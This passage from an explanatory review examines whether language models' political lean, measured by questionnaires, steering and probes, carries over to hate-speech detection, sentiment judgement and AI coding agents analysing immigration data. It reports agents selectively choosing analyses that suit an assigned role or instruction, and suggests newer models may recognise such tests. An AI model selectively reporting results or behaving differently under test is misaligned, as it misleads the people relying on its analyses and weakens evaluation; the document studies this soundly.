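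The other two models are less informative because Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer to 89% of the statements whatever the researchers did, and Gemma 2 to 95%. Hollbeck and colleagues also tried steering with a direction for moral reasoning, which contrasts following duties with weighing consequences. In Mistral, this changed answers to moral dilemmas as intended but had no effect on the political tests.

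*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found similarly limited transfer. Psychologists link some moral concerns, such as loyalty and respect for authority, to conservatism. The researchers steered 14 models along directions for such concerns, but only four models' descriptions of their own politics shifted as the theory predicts. The researchers note that they measured this with a single question and that chat training discourages models from stating a political position.

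A probe's party score can also reflect format. In *The Neutral Mask*, the chat model's average party score was on the Republican side, although its texts were balanced. Most of that score came from a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet. The largest contribution to the rest came from a feature for formal writing, such as numbered lists and cited statistics. Of the 20 tweets that Tam counted for this feature, 18 were by Republicans, so the probe had learned to treat the format as slightly Republican. Someone using the probe to monitor a model's politics could mistake a numbered list for a conservative opinion.

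### What steering did to answers on immigration

Kim and colleagues steered along a general liberal–conservative direction and reported the effect on immigration separately. Steering had the intended effect on all nine issues and was most reliable for immigration and abortion. They suggest steering was more reliable on these two issues because people take a wider range of stances on them than on, for example, free speech.

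This result supports the idea of a shared direction, but it doesn't show how far the stance on immigration moved. GPT-4o rated the writer's ideology, and some of the texts contain general political signals. Llama 2's conservative text on immigration ended by rejecting "socialism or globalism", which would make its writer look conservative on any subject. The study's nine issues also didn't include taxes, and the closest to an economic issue was the car workers' strike.

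Anthropic measured stances more directly, with multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration. The table shows the change in the share of conservative answers, in percentage points, as the researchers raised each feature from −5 to +5:

| Feature | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing ideologies | −47 | About −25 |
| Opposition to abortion | +50 | +21.6 |
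| Immigration | Not given | +3.9 |
| Political neutrality | +18 | +24 |

The left-wing feature lowered both kinds of conservative answer, and anti-immigration answers nearly disappeared. The feature for opposition to abortion also raised anti-immigration answers, with a transfer ratio of 0.43 (21.6/50). It had a much larger effect on anti-immigration answers than the immigration feature did. Anthropic had named the features after the kinds of text that activate them, so the immigration feature may represent the subject of immigration rather than a position on it.

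The neutrality feature raised anti-immigration answers by 24 points, slightly more than the 21.6 points for opposition to abortion, which makes the transfer from abortion harder to interpret. If the model originally chose anti-immigration answers less than half the time, anything that made its choices more even would raise their share. This could explain part of the abortion feature's effect too. The estimates are also noisy because the researchers sampled only ten answers per question.

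None of these studies steered a model's stance on taxes alone. To do that, the developer in the running example could collect pairs of conservative and liberal answers about taxes, calculate a direction from the difference in the model's activations, and add that direction to the activations while asking about immigration. The developer should also try a random direction of the same length. If the random direction moves the immigration answers just as far, the shift from the tax direction is probably a side effect of disturbing the model.

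## Whether a political lean carries over to other tasks

Most companies that use a language model have it remove abusive comments, sort documents or analyse data, and never ask for its opinion on immigration. If training on taxes has also moved a model's stance on immigration, its developer needs to know whether the model now treats comments about immigrants differently, or draws different conclusions from statistics about them. A questionnaire score has *predictive validity* if it helps to forecast behaviour outside the questionnaire.

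### Detecting hate speech

In 2023, Feng and colleagues pushed models left or right with further training and looked at whether the slant carried over to other tasks. According to Debevc and colleagues, Feng's team traced political slant from the training text into programs that detect hate speech and misinformation. According to *Persona Setting Pitfall* (Dong, Chin and colleagues, 2024), Feng's models were better at detecting hate speech and misinformation directed against the side they were aligned with. A model pushed to the right might therefore miss more abuse of one group and catch more of another, while its overall accuracy stayed the same.

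Debevc and colleagues gave examples from the same collection to the eight Gemma and Qwen models from their Political Compass experiments. They changed the models' politics with persona prompts instead of training. Each model had to decide whether a text was hate speech against a named group. The 13,320 English texts included 666 hateful and 666 harmless ones for each of ten groups. The groups were women, men, Black people, white people, Asian people, Latinx people, Muslims, Jews, Christians and LGBT+ people, but not immigrants.

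The personas had little effect on the overall hate-speech results, even though they could greatly change a model's position on the Political Compass. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model had an economic coordinate of −7.42 when playing a Marxist and +6.94 when playing a supporter of laissez-faire. In the hate-speech test, the standard deviation of each model's average probability of answering "hate" was at most 0.13, whether across political roles or across wordings of the same role. Rewording the instruction had about as large an effect.

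Model size and the target group affected accuracy more clearly. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random hateful text as more likely to be hateful than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The smallest Gemma model averaged 0.52 across the ten groups, and the largest averaged 0.69. The average AUC across the eight models ranged from 0.57 for texts about women to 0.69 for texts about LGBT+ people.

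Debevc and colleagues conclude that personas matter less than model size and target group, but the figures aren't directly comparable. A persona that raised the probability of "hate" by 0.1 for every text would leave AUC unchanged. The persona figure also averages over all ten groups, so if a conservative persona made a model flag more texts about Christians and fewer about Muslims, the two changes could cancel out. Feng and colleagues reported this kind of pattern, so the new result doesn't contradict theirs. The published results for individual groups cover only models without a persona.

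Those results can still be used to check whether a model's usual left lean affects how it treats different groups. This is how the largest Gemma model, which leaned left on the Compass, treated texts about five of the groups (the last column is calculated from the published precision and recall):

| Group | Hateful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LGBT+ people | 96% | 67% |
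| Black people | 80% | 63% |
| White people | 69% | 52% |
| Muslims | 69% | 50% |
| Christians | 60% | 25% |

A left-wing lean could explain the difference between LGBT+ people and Christians, but it wouldn't predict that the model would treat texts about Muslims and white people almost identically, as it did. All eight models had their highest AUC on either LGBT+ people or Christians and their lowest on either women or Black people. This includes the smallest Gemma model, which has no measurable political lean and does little better than guessing. Texts about some groups may be harder to judge. To find out, researchers would need matched texts that differ only in the group they mention.

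### Judging sentiment

Political roles did affect a second task, though not in a clearly political direction. Debevc and colleagues gave the same models 30 debate topics and had them decide whether each was positive or negative towards its subject. The dataset supplied the correct answers. Every kind of political persona made the models less accurate on average:

| Persona | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
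|---|---|
| Libertarian | −11.7 |
| Right | −11.1 |
| Left | −9.9 |
| Authoritarian | −9.3 |
| Centrist | −2.6 |

(Each of the first four rows combines two personas, so the authoritarian-left persona counts towards both "left" and "authoritarian".)

The left-wing and right-wing personas did almost equally badly. According to the researchers, this is because a strong role makes a model give the role's opinion of the subject when the task is to identify the topic's sentiment. A model playing a conservative might mark a topic as negative because a conservative would dislike its subject. The larger models, which follow roles better, also differed more from role to role. With only 30 topics, five of them economic, the test is too small to show which subjects a particular persona misjudges.

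A developer who checks only for bias could easily miss this kind of damage. For example, a customer-service model with a political persona may sort complaints less accurately without favouring either party's supporters.

### Party personas and hostility to the other side

People who identify with a party often dislike the other party's supporters. Dong and colleagues tested whether giving a language model a party persona produces something similar. They used 12 statements from political compass tests, six of which they classed as Republican and six as Democratic. GPT-4o rated its agreement with each statement 100 times, from −3 to +3, without a role and in each of two roles. The Republican role included the belief that government should provide fewer services and leave more to the free market, and the Democratic role included the opposite belief.

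| Role | Agreement with Republican statements | Agreement with Democratic statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.53 | +2.43 |
| Republican | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| Democrat | −2.54 | +2.84 |

When GPT-4o answered as a Republican, its agreement with Republican statements rose by 2.43 points and its agreement with Democratic ones fell by 2.97. Dong and colleagues call the first change ingroup bias and the second outgroup bias, and they conclude that outgroup bias is at least as strong. When the model answered as a Democrat, its agreement also changed more for Republican statements (1.02 points) than for Democratic ones (0.41). But it had little room to agree more with the Democratic statements, because its agreement with them started at 2.43 out of 3.

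"Outgroup bias" is a misleading name for this result because most of the statements concern policies and values, such as whether companies need environmental regulation and whether abortion should be illegal. Someone can oppose regulation without disliking the people who support it. A single shift to the right would also produce both changes, so the experiment doesn't show that the model acquired a separate hostility to Democrats.

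The researchers repeated the test with the belief about government but without the party label, and found the same pattern, though much weaker. This result is relevant to the running example because wanting a smaller government is close to wanting lower taxes, and the Republican statements include some on abortion and homosexuality. But they also include one on welfare and one on paying for better medical care, so these economic statements could account for much of the shift in the average.

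A test of hostility to immigrants should measure how a model treats people. For example, a model with a conservative persona could assess pairs of job applications that are identical except for the applicant's country of birth. Direct questions about immigrants may not be enough, because GPT-4 praised African Americans when asked about them directly but associated their dialect with laziness.

### Human researchers and immigration data

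A political lean can influence data analysis more, because the analyst has to make many choices that have no single right answer. In an experiment by Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke, 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before they started, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models, with results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

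In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) report that results varied with the researchers' views. Of the estimates from anti-immigration teams, 11.9% were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% of those from pro-immigration teams. After they adjusted for the teams' disciplines, experience and size, the two groups' average estimates differed by 0.085 (standard error 0.031), which is the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of the adjusted estimates.

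Combinations of five analysis choices accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. One was whether to measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad or by yearly net migration. Anonymous reviewers from the other teams, who saw the designs but not the results, gave politically moderate teams higher average marks than teams at either political extreme.

The finding is less secure than it appears from these numbers. Only nine teams were anti-immigration, and researchers' opinions were not randomly assigned. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argue that a coding error excluded 80 data points from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis, and that the effect is no longer significant after correction. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*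 that the claim of a coding error is false, and they stand by their conclusions. Until the dispute is resolved, the human result is an unreliable benchmark for language models.

### AI agents with the same data

An AI agent here is a language model that can write and run its own code to carry out a whole analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave the immigration question to 40 agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 in an anti-immigration role and 20 in a pro-immigration role. They told both groups to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its main finding. A different AI model reviewed the chosen analyses, and the researchers kept only those without major errors.

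The pro-immigration agents tended to report positive effects and the anti-immigration agents negative ones. The average gap was 0.020, which is 72% of the 0.028 gap the researchers calculated for human teams. A gap of 0.008 appeared even after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real relationship.

According to the agents' logs, the two groups got nearly the same results in the first round, then diverged as they tried different kinds of analysis. The pro-immigration agents more often measured immigration as a flow, which makes positive results more likely. When both groups found a negative association, an anti-immigration agent took it as evidence for its view, while a pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and planned to adjust for them. The gap widened further when the agents chose one final result.

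Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had found no such effect a month earlier. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each with a neutral prompt and 20 times each with an anti-immigration one. The latter described a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore wants tougher immigration laws. For both agents, the average estimate was −0.008 with the neutral prompt and −0.007 with the anti-immigration prompt. The number of runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, but increases this small could be due to chance.

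The comparison with people is weak here too. Alizadeh and colleagues split the human teams into thirds by their views on immigration policy. The most anti-immigration third had an average estimate of −0.013, compared with −0.001 for the middle third. Twenty runs might be too few to detect such a small difference in agents.

In November 2026, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment by Miao and colleagues with the same prompts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they got almost the same result: 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, no agent reported a significant result in the direction of its role. (The data file that Miao and colleagues had released assigned some respondents to the wrong country. Gunsilius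 and colleagues rebuilt it, but the older model showed the effect with both versions.)

### Why the experiments disagree

| Study | Models | Prompts compared | Result counted | Effect of the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anti- and pro-immigration | One analysis chosen from 100 | Gap of 0.020 |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Anti-immigration and neutral | Average of all analyses in a run | None detected |
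| Gunsilius and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | Anti- and pro-immigration | One analysis chosen from 100 | None in the role's direction |

The change of model best explains the difference between the first and last rows, since the prompts were the same and the older model still showed the effect. It isn't clear what changed in the newer models. They may have learned to separate a stated belief from the evidence, or to recognise this kind of test.

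The June study also averaged every analysis in a run, so it couldn't detect an agent picking the one result that suits its role, which produced part of the gap in the July study. The June study also had no pro-immigration prompt. In the July study, 71% of the acceptable analyses gave a negative estimate, so an agent without a role would probably lean towards a negative result anyway. An anti-immigration role would then change the result less than a pro-immigration one.

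None of these experiments tests political ideology alone. The roles in the July study specified a scientific belief about the effects of immigration, and Miao and colleagues sorted the human teams by their belief in the hypothesis rather than by the immigration policy they wanted. Someone can expect immigration to weaken support for the welfare state and still want more immigration. The 72% figure is therefore not a comparison with the political gap that Borjas and Breznau reported.

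### Selecting results without a political lean

Newer agents can still be selective about which results they report, even if their assigned politics don't determine the selection. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna a request from a fictional researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, who wanted the "most compelling finding" for a policy briefing. The agent led with a result that was awkward for the client. Support for government help for the unemployed was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale where the immigrant share of the population was 10 percentage points higher. It chose this result because it was the clearest of the six it had tried.

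Thirteen of 20 reruns led with the same analysis, as did 11 of 20 runs with a matching anti-immigration request. The researchers then reran the agent on smaller sets of countries. It chose the analysis in 79 of 500 sets where the result looked at least as strong as in the full data, and in 32 of 500 where it looked weaker. So the agent was choosing analyses for their statistical strength, and the client's politics seemed to make little difference.

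Direct instructions had a much larger effect than assigned beliefs. In another condition, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20 with the neutral prompt, although its estimates barely changed. With the neutral prompt, half of its conclusions cited a rule, fixed in advance, for what would count as support, but only two did with the new instruction. Codex changed much less, supporting the hypothesis in five runs, up from three.

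Claude Code was following an instruction, so this isn't evidence of a political lean. But it means anyone checking for political bias has to read an agent's conclusions as well as its numbers. A client who wants a particular answer about immigration may be able to get it from a model regardless of how it scores on a political questionnaire.

### What a questionnaire score predicts

A questionnaire score gives some idea of which way a model's written answers will lean, although format and wording can change the result. The score is much less useful for predicting behaviour on other tasks. Steering Llama 2 to the right made its essays more conservative but its predicted votes more favourable to Joe Biden. Personas that moved a model across most of the Political Compass barely changed how often it called a text hateful, and assigning newer agents openly anti-immigration roles didn't shift their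 estimates towards that view.

Most of this evidence comes from prompts. Further training, which Feng and colleagues used, could have a larger effect on other tasks. Evidence about one model also goes out of date quickly. Gunsilius and colleagues cite Queen and Zou, who found that most published findings about language models weaken or disappear within 15 months.

The most obvious missing test is whether models' political scores predict how well they detect hate speech against each group. Debevc and colleagues have both sets of results for eight models but have left the correlation for a later version of their paper. With eight models, a rank correlation weaker than about 0.74 could easily be chance. Model size would also distort the result, because the larger models lean further left and detect hate speech better, so the two would correlate even if neither affected the other.

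A better test would change the politics of a single model and use matched texts. The developer could write abusive comments about immigrants, make a second version of each that targets people born in the country, and calculate:

gap = share flagged when the target is immigrants − share flagged when the target is native-born people

Suppose the original model flags 80% of both versions, so its gap is zero. After the tax training, its questionnaire answers turn against immigration, and it flags 70% of the comments about immigrants but still 80% of the others, so the gap is −10 percentage points. If a copy trained on neutral text keeps a gap of zero, the political training probably caused the change. The developer would also need to test harmless comments. If the model also flags fewer of the harmless comments about immigrants, it might only have become more reluctant to call any comment about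 immigrants hateful.

A single result like this would show that the training changed both the answers and the moderation. To learn whether the score predicts the size of the gap, the developer would have to train many copies to different positions on immigration, repeat the test on each, and check whether the copies with the most anti-immigration scores also have the largest gaps.
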